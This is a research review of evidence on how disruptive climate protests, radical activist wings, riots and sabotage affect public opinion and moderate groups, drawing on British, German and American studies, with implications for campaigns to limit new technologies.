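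By 19 April, 63% of respondents knew about Just Stop Oil's protests. Only 18% supported them, and 56% opposed them. The surveys also measured support for the group's goals, such as an end to new oil and gas licences, without mentioning the group. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.61 before the protests and 4.67 afterwards. The uncertainty range for that change ran from a fall of 0.03 standard deviations to a rise of 0.10, so any overall loss of support in those three weeks was probably tiny.

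Social Change Lab also reported that the share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, an increase of about 1.7 million people. This result is weak because it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09) after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. They found no significant increase in willingness to donate, volunteer or join civil disobedience. Nobody checked whether the people who said they were willing later took part.

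A reader of Social Change Lab's report thought a few days might be too soon for a backlash to appear. The researchers replied that they would have expected some sign of one at the height of the disruption, but agreed that their surveys would miss a change that began weeks later. Another critic raised social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that seem respectable. Protests might make people feel they ought to express support for climate action, which could hide a real loss of support. The researchers thought this unlikely, given that most of the public disapproved of the protests. This does not fully answer the objection, because a person can disapprove of a blockade and still feel obliged to sound concerned about the climate.

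Other events could also have pushed opinion in either direction. The war in Ukraine dominated the news, an international panel of climate scientists published a major report on 4 April, and the British government released an energy strategy two days later.

### What newspapers reported

People who never encountered a roadblock learned about it mainly through the news. In the pattern of coverage known as the protest paradigm, journalists focus on disorder, rely on official sources and quote bystanders as the voice of the public, which makes the protest look illegitimate. A report on a blockade might begin with the traffic jam, quote a police officer and a stranded driver, and leave out what the protesters wanted. Journalists can write such a story out of routine, without deliberate hostility, although political hostility seems to make the pattern stronger.

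Berglund and colleagues tracked British newspaper coverage of Just Stop Oil from March 2022 to March 2025. The group received far more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. An Extinction Rebellion march in April 2023 drew 100 to 1,000 times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil's small disruptive actions still overshadowed it in that month's press.

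Most of this attention went to the disruption. A news database labelled the largest share of the articles "Civil Unrest", followed by "Crime/Legal Action". "Tennis" appeared almost as often as "Climate Change", because activists had interrupted Wimbledon. One benefit was that climate change reached the sports pages, where 427 articles mentioned it in July 2023, compared with an average of 157. But the coverage of the group was often contemptuous. Almost a third of the *Daily Mail*'s print articles about it contained a word such as "zealots", "clowns" or "idiot".

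The *Mail* was much kinder to the people who cut down cameras in London's Ultra Low Emission Zone. It called them "activists" or "vigilantes" and quoted members of the public who considered them heroes. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the *Mail*'s hostility towards Just Stop Oil had less to do with disruption or lawbreaking than with the group's cause. If they are right, a group that wants to limit a technology can expect harsher coverage from newspapers that favour the technology, whatever tactics it chooses.

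News coverage also stated the demand less often over time. Berglund and colleagues compared articles from April 2022 and June 2023 and found that the share quoting activists had roughly halved, while quotations from politicians, businesses and the public had become more common. Police quotations became rarer, which does not fit the paradigm's emphasis on official sources. Even the left-leaning *Guardian* clearly stated the demand in only 2 of 34 articles in June 2023, down from 19 of 27 in April 2022. Overall, about 14% of articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences.

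In July 2023 the researchers asked a non-representative sample of 250 people what the group wanted. Although 83% had heard of the group, only 17 of them could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy.

Newspapers wrote far more about licences as the campaign went on, publishing 106 articles in March 2023 and 1,304 that August. Licence coverage tended to rise with coverage of Just Stop Oil, often slightly later, so the protests may have helped put the issue on the agenda. But the two main parties had taken opposite sides on licences that summer, and newspapers would have covered their dispute anyway. In the months when Just Stop Oil received the most coverage, articles about licences did not increase to match, because newspapers were focusing on the group itself.

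German news coverage differed in a similar way between disruptive and conventional groups. *From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames* (Meyer, Farjam and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,632 articles from 21 German news sources. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, written by the same team, journalists usually linked Fridays for Future, the youth movement behind the school strikes, to its goals. Coverage of Last Generation focused on extremism and criminality in every kind of outlet, most heavily in right-leaning and tabloid media. Some of this difference was surely accurate reporting, since Last Generation broke the law far more often. But right-wing populist outlets portrayed both groups as criminal, so protesting lawfully only partly protected a group from such coverage.

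Meyer said in an interview that Last Generation's actions seemed to have had "rather negative outcomes" in Germany, and that hostile coverage had very likely shaped how people saw the movements. The newspaper analysis did not include a survey of readers, so the claim about how coverage affected them is an informed opinion.

### Why did support for a licence ban fall?

Public concern about climate change stayed high and steady throughout Just Stop Oil's campaign. In a 2023 YouGov survey for Berglund and colleagues, 82% of respondents agreed that climate change was an important issue, while 16% had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. Among 2019 Conservative voters, 74% agreed and 4% viewed the group favourably.

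Opinion on the demand itself was less stable. In May 2023 more people supported than opposed a ban on new North Sea licences. The two sides were level in June, and opponents led in July. In a differently worded poll on 31 July, 42% thought the government was right to issue new licences and 27% thought it was wrong. By February 2025 supporters of a ban led again, in similar proportions to May 2023. Between 22% and 29% answered "Don't know" in the polls on a ban, which suggests that many people had no firm view.

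Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government was much more likely than a backlash against Just Stop Oil to have caused the fall in support for a ban on new oil and gas licences. Ministers argued that new licences would reduce Britain's dependence on imports after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called the opposition Labour Party, which favoured a ban, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The researchers note that Conservative voters accounted for most of the shift, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards a ban. They also argue that Just Stop Oil was unlikely to have turned people against a ban when most of them didn't know the group was demanding one.

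Neither point rules out the group as a cause. Conservative voters were the most likely to trust a Conservative minister, but they also disliked Just Stop Oil the most, so a backlash against the group would have appeared among the same voters. The test of what people knew was also strict, since people who thought the group wanted to end all fossil fuel use immediately were counted as wrong. Someone with that impression could still have become keener on North Sea oil out of irritation, because it is clear from the group's name alone that it opposes oil.

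The timing slightly favours the researchers' explanation. By May 2023, Just Stop Oil had been disrupting daily life for over a year, and its attack on a Van Gogh painting had caused a huge spike in coverage, yet supporters of a ban were still ahead. They lost that lead once the parties began to fight over licences. But the group's coverage also rose steeply that summer, and the series has no earlier poll to show whether support had already fallen before May 2023. The recovery fits both explanations, because by February 2025 the Conservatives had lost power and Just Stop Oil was in the news much less.

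The two explanations may be connected, because Shapps used Just Stop Oil's unpopularity to attack the policy. Researchers could test this by giving some people the energy-security argument alone and others the same argument with a reference to the group. If the second version reduced support for a ban more, Just Stop Oil would have contributed to the fall even though the government spread the message. Government messaging is the more likely main cause, but without such a test, researchers can't rule out that Just Stop Oil contributed. Two of the paper's three authors disclose that they have belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience.

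For technology limits in general, the episode suggests that support can be fragile when many people are undecided and a government opposes the measure.

### Interviews just before and after German protests

Brehm and Gruhl's *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* uses a large German household survey that runs throughout the year. It compares people who happened to be interviewed in the two weeks before a prominent climate protest with people interviewed in the two weeks after it. This short window limits the time for other events to change opinion. The 17 protests, held between 2016 and 2020, ranged from marches to blockades of coal mines.

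The share of people with any concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. It rose by 1.6 points after confrontational protests and by 1.0 after marches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Concern did not fall significantly in any group examined, including right-leaning respondents, and there were signs of an increase up to six weeks later. Worry about crime also rose, by 1.1 points. Brehm and Gruhl suggest that news of protesters breaking the law may have made people more sensitive to crime, as one would expect from the protest paradigm.

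This design works only if the people interviewed before and after each protest were similar, and if nothing else changed opinion at the same time. The first assumption looks sound, because the survey's organisers planned the interviews well in advance and the two groups had similar characteristics. The second is harder to check. The researchers found no effect when they tested made-up protest dates, so they were not simply measuring a long-term rise in concern.

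Most of the confrontational protests in the study targeted coal mines and other industrial sites rather than commuters, so they resemble a blockade of a laboratory or a power station more closely than Last Generation's road blockades do. But the survey asked about concern about climate change, and Brehm and Gruhl say they cannot tell from their data whether people supported climate policies or the protesters.

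Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, used the same household survey to study Last Generation's road blockades and paint attacks. He compared cities that had a protest with cities that had none in the same weeks of 2022, and found no significant effect on support for the Green Party or on strong worry about the climate. With only 29 suitable protests, the estimates were very imprecise. The margin of error for the effect on strong climate worry ranged from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 12. The comparison would also miss any effect that national news, which Last Generation depended on heavily, had on all cities equally.

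Streyczek found that support for the Greens and concern about the environment rose one or two days before the protests, then declined over the next three days. Last Generation usually kept its plans secret, so people were probably not reacting to the protest in advance. Streyczek suspects that news about the environment affected both local opinion and local activists' willingness to protest. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the drop in support as such news faded could look like a backlash against the protest.

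Comparisons over longer periods are even harder to interpret. Europa-Universität Flensburg's *Climate Change Skepticism in Germany is Rising Sharply* reports that scepticism about climate change and climate policy grew between 2022 and 2023, especially among people with right-wing views and little trust in the government. Last Generation was most active in 2023, so the increase could reflect a slow backlash against the protests that surveys over a few weeks would miss, but it could just as well reflect anger at the government's climate policies.

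### Fourteen American movements

Researchers tend to study famous protests, which may have been unusually effective. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) reduced this problem by picking 14 major waves of protest between 2017 and 2022 from a database of nearly all American protests. These included the Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives for gun control, a climate strike and the protests after police killed George Floyd. They tracked online activity and used large surveys, including one with roughly 500,000 respondents over 18 months.

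Online interest in the protesters' issue surged when a movement began but returned to normal within about ten days. More people also named the issue as one of the country's most important problems, but this increase faded after three or four months. The events that set off the protests may have caused part of it. When Gethin and Pons looked only at movements planned in advance, such as the annual Women's Marches, the increase was much smaller and disappeared after a month.

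Opinions on policy did not shift in counties with protests relative to counties without them, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than one percentage point. Comparing counties misses any nationwide effect of media coverage, but national trends did not clearly shift around the planned movements either. Even the first Women's March, which drew over four million people, did not consistently change attitudes.

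The American results suggest that attention does not automatically turn into agreement. They are weaker evidence about disruption, because most of the 14 movements relied on lawful marches. They also concern subjects such as gun control and immigration, on which American voters had already taken sides, whereas voters have not yet done so on a new technology. A brief rise in attention could matter more if it coincided with a decision about a licence or a new rule.

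Only the protests over George Floyd's death were followed by a clear change in policy views. The share of liberal answers to questions about race rose by about 4 points nationwide, but the rise was much smaller when Gethin and Pons compared counties with and without protests, and it depended on the statistical method used. They therefore cannot rule out that the killing itself and the coverage of it, rather than the protests, changed people's minds. Protests that follow a serious accident with a technology would raise the same problem.

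## When do radical wings and violence help or hurt a movement?

A radical group can make its moderate allies more popular, but in most studies the gain is small and support for the movement's policy doesn't grow. Violence is riskier. Some movements have lost votes and supporters because of riots, although voters in Los Angeles became more liberal after the 1992 riots.

A radical group could increase or reduce support for a movement's moderates. Suppose one group blockades a laboratory while another lobbies for stricter licences. The lobbyists may look reasonable next to the blockade and win supporters, which is a contrast effect. Or people may see both groups as a single campaign and blame the lobbyists for a blockade they had nothing to do with. Psychologists call this kind of guilt by association assimilation. Both reactions can occur in the same audience, so a survey may find no change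 because the two effects cancel out.

Whether a group counts as radical depends on the audience. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines radicalism by how far outsiders accept a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate, so a sit-in may seem extreme to one generation and respectable to the next. Moderates can gain even without a change in public opinion if officials would rather negotiate with them than deal with the radicals.

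### Donations to civil rights groups

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", published the first systematic test of it in 1984. He found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations as militant Black activists became more prominent. Haines had reasoned that these donors would stop giving if, as many people believed, the militants had provoked a white backlash that damaged the whole movement.

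*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) describes the fuller version of Haines's study, published as a book in 1988. Haines ranked seven organisations from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. He traced the money each received between 1952 and 1970 from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell for the two most radical groups, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality.

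Supporters of disruptive protest often cite this work. Waging Nonviolence, for example, calls the theory "fairly well demonstrated in history". But Morgan notes that 46% of the outside income in Haines's data was either estimated or missing. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of the gaps were in the accounts of the more radical groups. Haines was trying to explain the income of moderate groups, whose records were more complete.

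Showing that the radicals caused the increase is harder. News of segregation and of attacks on peaceful protesters could have drawn recruits to radical groups and donations to moderate ones at the same time. Causation could also run the other way, since a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is winning the public's attention, as Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) note in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Donors are also an unusual audience, because a foundation choosing between seven organisations knows how they differ, while a newspaper reader may not.

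Haines also argued that radicals helped moderates win legislation. In 1964 and 1965, during a racial crisis, Congress passed four major laws, including the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, that met long-standing demands of the moderate groups. Morgan objects that Haines credited the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable, yet left both out of his analysis of income. The Black Panther Party was also not founded until 1966, after these laws passed. The radicals of the early 1960s were mostly people who held sit-ins and rode segregated buses, so Haines's evidence bears more on nonviolent disruption than on violence.

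### An experiment that kept the moderates the same

Simpson and colleagues tested cause and effect by running two experiments with invented groups. The participants were 2,772 Americans from an online panel of paid workers, 1,116 in the first experiment and 1,656 in the second. Each participant read about one group, answered questions about it, and then read about a moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and agenda separately and kept the moderate group's description the same.

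The first experiment concerned animal rights. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, threw blood on delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocated violence against farmers. The moderate group demonstrated against inhumane farming. The second experiment concerned the climate. Its first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and attacked employees' cars.

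When one group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the first experiment, on animal rights, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both are small gains of about 0.14 standard deviations. In the second experiment, willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event also rose by about 4 points out of 100. The radical group lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, its support fell by almost a full point, roughly four times the moderates' gain.

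The radical agenda made no detectable difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to present themselves well. But the average results leave out a pattern that could matter to campaigns for a ban.

| First group's agenda | Support for moderates, animal rights (1–7): peaceful → radical tactics | Support for moderates, climate (100-point scale): peaceful → radical tactics |
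|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.90 → 5.32 | 68.4 → 73.5 |
| Radical | 5.12 → 5.17 | 70.2 → 72.8 |

In both experiments, the moderates gained more when the radicals had a modest demand. In the animal rights experiment, the moderates gained almost nothing when the radical group also wanted to end all use of animals for food. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.064 and p = 0.37), so they are only weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a group that disrupts traffic to demand a total ban on a technology would help its moderate allies less than one that does so to demand safety inspections.

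A radical demand may still influence public debate in ways the experiments could not detect. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites Schifeling and Hoffman (2019), who concluded that a radical campaign against fossil fuels had improved how the media framed the climate debate. The campaign was radical in its demand that investors sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, but its tactics were peaceful.

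### Why the experiment favours a positive result

Simpson and colleagues believe that contrast explains the moderates' gain in support. Participants who had just read about radical tactics rated the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. As in the experiments on the activist's dilemma, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the change in support.

The climate experiment also seems to show slight guilt by association, although contrast had the stronger effect overall. Participants who had read about radical tactics thought other people would approve of the moderates more, and this belief was associated with higher support. After the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect of the radical tactics on support was negative.

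The researchers acknowledge that their method may have made participants more likely to contrast the two groups. Participants read about both within minutes, while outside the experiment weeks might pass between a story about a blockade and a story about a lobbying group. By then a reader might remember only that "climate activists" had done something objectionable. Participants also heard no politician or newspaper claim that the two groups were secretly allied. On the other hand, the moderates never condemned the radicals, and doing so might have increased the moderates' gain.

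The comparison is also narrow. The experiments paired the moderates with either a radical group or a peaceful one, so they do not measure how the moderates would have done alone. This is the right comparison for campaigners deciding how an existing second group should behave, but it is less helpful to those deciding whether to create a radical group.

The most important finding for technology limits is that radical tactics increased support for the moderates but neither raised nor lowered support for climate policies or willingness to eat less meat. This looks better for radicals than the earlier experiments on the activist's dilemma, in which extreme protest usually reduced support for the cause. The results may differ because everyone in the newer experiments also read about a peaceful group.

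### A fracking ban and a failed replication

Dasch and colleagues tested whether moderate groups gain support, and radical groups lose it, when people see the two together. In each of two experiments, participants read a fictional newspaper article about two groups that were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. The description of a peaceful or violent group stayed the same whichever group appeared beside it. The researchers measured support as willingness, on a scale from 1 to 7, to join a group's protests, donate money to it or share its posts.

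In the first experiment, 485 people in Britain read about students who opposed a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Average support for the moderate students was 4.12 when another group harassed people and injured a security guard, compared with 3.36 when that group was peaceful. The difference of 0.50 standard deviations was more than three times the gain that Simpson and colleagues found.

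The second experiment is more relevant to technology limits because its fictional movement wanted a US county to ban fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from rock. The 455 American participants supported the moderates slightly more when the other group was violent (3.83 against 3.56), but this difference could be due to chance. The contrast mainly hurt the radicals, whose support averaged 1.91 when they appeared beside a peaceful group and 2.70 beside another violent one.

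In the fracking experiment, sympathetic participants supported the moderates about half a point more when the other group was violent, while opponents' support did not change. This suggests that a radical flank may do more to energise people who already agree than to convert others. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between the two audiences' reactions was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

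Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect on support for the moderates (0.03 standard deviations). Because the sample was small, the margin of error is about plus or minus 0.35. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.50 but compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues measured. Kane also notes that the new participants were less conservative than the original ones and included more men.

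In the largest test, the French experiment in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, radicals reduced support for the cause without a compensating gain for their allies. Together, the experiments suggest that radicals slightly increase support for their allies in some settings and have no effect on it in others.

### The motorway blockades of November 2022

People have no past experience of an invented group or its disruption. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for a flank effect during a real campaign. From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway that circles London, by climbing gantries above it. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people just before the protests and again afterwards. The survey used Friends of the Earth,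 a long-established environmental organisation, as the moderate group.

In Social Change Lab's study, support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. That link is better evidence of Just Stop Oil's effect than the overall increase, because the COP27 climate summit started during the same fortnight and could have improved everyone's opinion of environmental groups.

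The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth was also modest. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each additional point was associated with a 0.09-point increase in support. If both figures use the survey's own scales, greater awareness accounts for about 0.02 points of a total increase of 0.06, or roughly a third. The protests can't have added much new awareness, since 87% of respondents had heard of Just Stop Oil before the campaign started.

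The researchers argue that the summit does not explain the link. If people had simply been following climate news more closely, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with growing support for climate policies. Policy support did rise, from 4.28 to 4.49, but the rise was not concentrated among people whose awareness had grown. The association between the two changes was slightly negative, though this could have been due to chance. The argument is good, but it is awkward for campaigners because it means that the protests' apparent boost in support for Friends of the Earth did not come with more support for the policies the group wants.

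Social Change Lab found signs that the public was dividing. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who did not. The pattern was clear in comparisons of people's overall awareness but not in changes during the campaign, so it may reflect who pays attention to Just Stop Oil rather than the effect of the protests.

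Like the experiments, the survey has the weakness that it asked about both groups back to back, which invited comparison. Social Change Lab also suggests that the effect may work best in large movements, where the public can easily distinguish the factions. A campaign against a new technology may have no well-known moderate group, like Friends of the Earth, to benefit from the contrast with a group that stages blockades.

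### Different readers, different effects

German news coverage suggests that a radical group can help its allies with one audience and hurt them with another. Mayrhofer and colleagues used a language model to classify attitudes towards Fridays for Future in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets, and checked its classifications against human ones. They then compared how those attitudes changed after coverage of the radical group Last Generation with how they changed after coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

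When Last Generation had received heavy news coverage in the previous 30 days, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than the baseline predicted, and so were readers' comments on left-leaning sites. Comments on right-leaning sites were less favourable. The positive effects did not last, and the effect on left-leaning sites' comments turned negative as coverage of Last Generation accumulated. People who comment on news sites are not typical citizens, but a survey that averaged the two audiences could easily have found no effect because their reactions were opposite.

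Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, found that Republicans and Democrats reacted alike. The results may differ because their participants read neutral descriptions of unknown groups, while the German readers learned about a notorious group from newspapers that shared their politics.

Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research in *Rebels With a Cause* (2025) and concluded that a radical flank can either strengthen or weaken the moderates and rarely leaves them unaffected, according to the University of Hamburg. Researchers and journals tend to prefer clear results, so the published studies may understate how often a radical flank has no effect. The review found that many effects were positive but that a negative one "seems more likely" when the radicals use violence. The moderates can benefit even if the public doesn't like the radicals, as long as people understand the radicals' concerns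 and do not think they have crossed a moral boundary.

That boundary varies between countries. Hendrik Meyer, who studies climate communication at the University of Hamburg, suggests that blocking roads in Germany, where he calls the car a "sacred cow", may offend people the way violence does elsewhere. If he is right, researchers need to know what the local public values before they can classify a tactic as safe or dangerous.

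### Riots and elections

The best-known evidence that violence backfires comes from American elections. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates a vote share 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points larger. Nonviolent protests also led newspapers and members of Congress to talk more about civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about controlling disorder.

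Places that have riots differ from places that don't, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of riots on votes. After Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, riots were less common where it was raining, and rain that month should not have affected the November presidential election in any other way. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to decide the election for Richard Nixon. The range is wide, and the method fails if the rainy areas were moving towards the Democrats for some other reason. This is a real possibility because rain falls over whole regions, and regions have their own politics.

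Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) had a cleaner but smaller comparison. They were already running a survey in Barcelona in May 2016 when the eviction of squatters from a former bank led to several nights of rioting. Support for 15-M, the broad anti-austerity movement that had filled Spanish squares in 2011, was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riots began than among those interviewed before. The drop was smaller among the movement's core supporters than among weak supporters and outsiders. Since most of 15-M's protests had been peaceful, this is one of the clearest cases of guilt by association in the research. The survey ended too soon to show whether the drop lasted.

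The main counterexample is the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which began after a jury failed to convict police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) compared local votes on spending for public schools with votes on spending for universities, before the riots and in the election that June, because they expected people who sympathised with poor Black neighbourhoods to favour the schools. They found a marked shift towards spending on schools. It appeared to come mostly from Black and white residents whom the events had moved to register and vote, and these new voters were still voting more than a decade later.

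This study shows that a riot need not produce a conservative backlash. It cannot separate the riot's effect from that of the verdict that provoked it, since both happened on the same day. Some of the new voters may have registered out of anger at the acquittals even without a riot. Support for school funding is also only distantly related to police conduct, which the rioters were protesting.

In a separate 2022 study, Shuman and colleagues combined records of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests with survey answers about the movement's main policy goals. Conservatives living in relatively liberal areas supported those goals more if both peaceful and violent protests had taken place nearby. The violence was limited, and the great majority of that year's protests were peaceful. The researchers did not choose where the protests happened, so conservatives in those places may have differed from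 conservatives elsewhere in ways the records did not capture.

### Why these findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different people's responses. Wasow estimated the effect on white voters across the country, most of whom experienced the riots through the news. Enos and colleagues studied people who lived in or near the affected city, including Black residents who shared the rioters' grievance. A riot can mobilise sympathisers in one city while frightening voters elsewhere, so both results could be correct.

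Voters also had different choices in the two cases. In 1968, those worried about disorder could turn to candidates who promised to restore order, as Nixon did. The Los Angeles ballot on schools had no such option, so voters could respond to the riots only by voting for or against more spending. If the public can choose between limiting a technology and stopping protesters who commit crimes, it may well choose the latter.

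People also judge violence by what provoked it. Millions had watched the film of the police beating Rodney King, and many had seen George Floyd die on video in 2020, but the grievance of squatters who had lost a building in Barcelona was much less familiar. Ebbinghaus (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, interviewed 37 Black Lives Matter activists in Minneapolis and St Paul, who justified riots partly as a response to state violence. They also believed that riots impose economic costs and make later nonviolent protest more credible, though they acknowledged the risk to the movement's reputation. The wider public may not accept the reasons these committed activists gave.

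Opponents of a new technology find radical tactics hard to justify because they are usually warning about harm that might happen. Even a well-founded warning is less compelling than footage of a killing. An accident with identifiable victims could make such tactics easier to justify, but it would also increase support for limits by itself.

### Armed wings

Some largely nonviolent movements have existed alongside armed groups with the same aim. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) compared 106 primarily nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Campaigns with an armed group alongside them were no more likely to succeed than those without one. But they attracted fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants succeeded less often, so Chenoweth and Schock concluded that armed groups did indirect harm.

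Chenoweth and Schock also examined individual cases and found that armed groups clearly damaged the Burmese uprising of 1988 and the South African campaign against apartheid between 1952 and 1961. In the Philippines in the 1980s and in South Africa between 1983 and 1994, armed groups had mixed effects, and the nonviolent campaigns won despite them. In an analysis of climate sabotage, the Carnegie Endowment credits the armed wing of the African National Congress with making the apartheid government more willing to negotiate with Nelson Mandela. Chenoweth and Schock's account of the later years is consistent with that claim, but not with the idea that armed struggle generally helped.

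*A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) used related data on similar movements, and Dasch and colleagues list it among the studies that found a positive effect on a campaign's progress. Progress is a looser measure than final success, since a campaign can win concessions one year and collapse the next.

All of this evidence is about movements that wanted to replace a government, often a dictatorship that allowed no legal opposition. Campaigners for limits on a technology instead need the existing government to pass a rule and enforce it for years. The finding that violence drives away participants probably still applies, because ordinary people in a democracy have even less reason to attend a protest that might turn violent.

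### The argument over sabotage

Some climate activists argue that damaging machines is acceptable but harming people is not. The best-known advocate is Andreas Malm, a professor of human ecology in Sweden, who argues that decades of peaceful protest have failed to stop new investment in fossil fuels. He thinks sabotage would raise the cost of that investment and make moderate climate groups look like reasonable negotiating partners.

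The Carnegie Endowment sets out several objections to radical tactics. Gunderson and Charles, two scholars who favour nonviolence, think that property destruction will probably reduce public support for climate policy. They also think it will almost certainly bring more repression, leading to a conflict that activists would lose. Laurence Delina warns that opponents could label the movement terrorist and that its leaders could not control less principled members. Benjamin Sovacool and Alexander Dunlap are more open to "unsavory" actions in some circumstances, but they too expect violence against people to backfire.

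Critics of sabotage often cite Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's finding that nonviolent resistance movements since 1900 have succeeded twice as often as violent ones. The Carnegie Endowment rightly questions the comparison, because the study compared mass movements with armed insurgencies, and damage to an unoccupied building site resembles neither. Direct evidence is scarce because climate sabotage has been rare and mostly confined to rich countries. Farrer and Klein (2022), cited by Dasch and colleagues, found that the American Green Party received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had taken place nearby. That fits guilt by association, but the party is so small that its losses are weak evidence about most voters.

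Strikes give defenders of economic pressure a stronger historical case. Kevin Young argues that the movements against slavery and for labour rights won by threatening elites' profits, not by first winning over a majority. The Carnegie Endowment cites the sit-down strike of 1936–37, in which workers occupied a few essential General Motors factories and the company eventually accepted their union. Carnegie doubts that climate activists could do the same, because fossil fuels are part of everyday life everywhere. Sabotage large enough to matter could also raise energy prices and turn the public against climate action. The backlash over prices would be smaller for a technology that few people rely on yet, but the risks of lost support and harsher policing would remain.

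Strikers can offer to go back to work, so the company knows what it gains by conceding. Saboteurs usually act in secret and cannot restore what they have destroyed, and a company has little reason to believe that a concession would satisfy all of them. Shuman and colleagues argue in their review that pressure works best when people expect it to stop. If they are right, sabotage is a poor way to bargain even if it is expensive for its target.

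### Keeping the groups apart

The evidence for contrast comes from cases where the public could see two distinct groups. In the experiments, the groups had different names and tactics, and the M25 survey had separate questions about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates could set themselves further apart by publicly dissociating themselves from the radicals, but they did not test this. Moderates who did so might also lose the goodwill of activists who belong to both groups, which studies of public opinion would not measure.

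Opponents have good reason to link a movement's moderates to its radicals. When the Conservative minister Grant Shapps tied the Labour Party to Just Stop Oil, he was trying to make Labour share the blame for the group's actions instead of looking moderate beside it. Companies can try the same in court. During the protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline in the United States, two activists acting on their own set fire to construction machinery. A jury later held Greenpeace liable for hundreds of millions of dollars for defamation and other claims. The verdict did not depend on the fires, but it shows that a large organisation can face ruinous costs over a protest movement it did not control. Simpson and colleagues expect that successfully linking the groups would weaken the moderates' gain or even reverse it. Nobody has yet tested this by adding a politician's accusation to the description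 of the moderate group.

Such accusations would be easier to believe if the groups shared staff, funders or slogans, or if the movement were small. In a young campaign against a new technology, the same few dozen people may both write the policy papers and block roads, and the public has little chance to learn which organisation did what.

Of the conditions under which a radical wing might hurt its movement, researchers agree most on harm to people, but experiments support that condition least. In the study by Dasch and colleagues, the group that injured a security guard produced the largest gain for moderates in any of these experiments. Simpson and colleagues also found gains when activists attacked employees' cars. Readers of a short fictional article seem able to condemn the radical group and still support the moderate one, even when someone gets hurt.

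Real violence has consequences that experiments with fictional articles leave out. It can dominate the news for weeks, as the riots of the 1960s did, and shift the debate from the protesters' demand to public safety. It gives opponents a reason to blame the whole movement and keeps cautious people away from the next march. The evidence from Barcelona, the 1968 election and the armed campaigns includes these consequences, so it outweighs the experiments, and it suggests that violence hurts a movement. The field evidence on peaceful disruption is thinner, but it suggests that such disruption slightly helps the moderates.

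## Does it matter whether protesters target artworks, companies or executives?

People find a protest easier to justify when its target is connected to the complaint, though most still disapprove of the disruption. Experiments have not shown that choosing a related target makes people more willing to support a technology limit. The choice matters more when protesters want to put direct pressure on the target, because only some targets can give in without serious losses.

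Some targets cause the harm that protesters oppose, as an oil terminal does for opponents of fossil fuels. Others only symbolize it, such as a museum that takes an oil company's money. A famous painting usually has no link to the demand except the one protesters draw themselves. Whether a target is a cause or a symbol also depends on what the protesters want. A robotaxi is a direct cause for people who want driverless cars off their streets, but only a symbol for people angry at technology companies in general.

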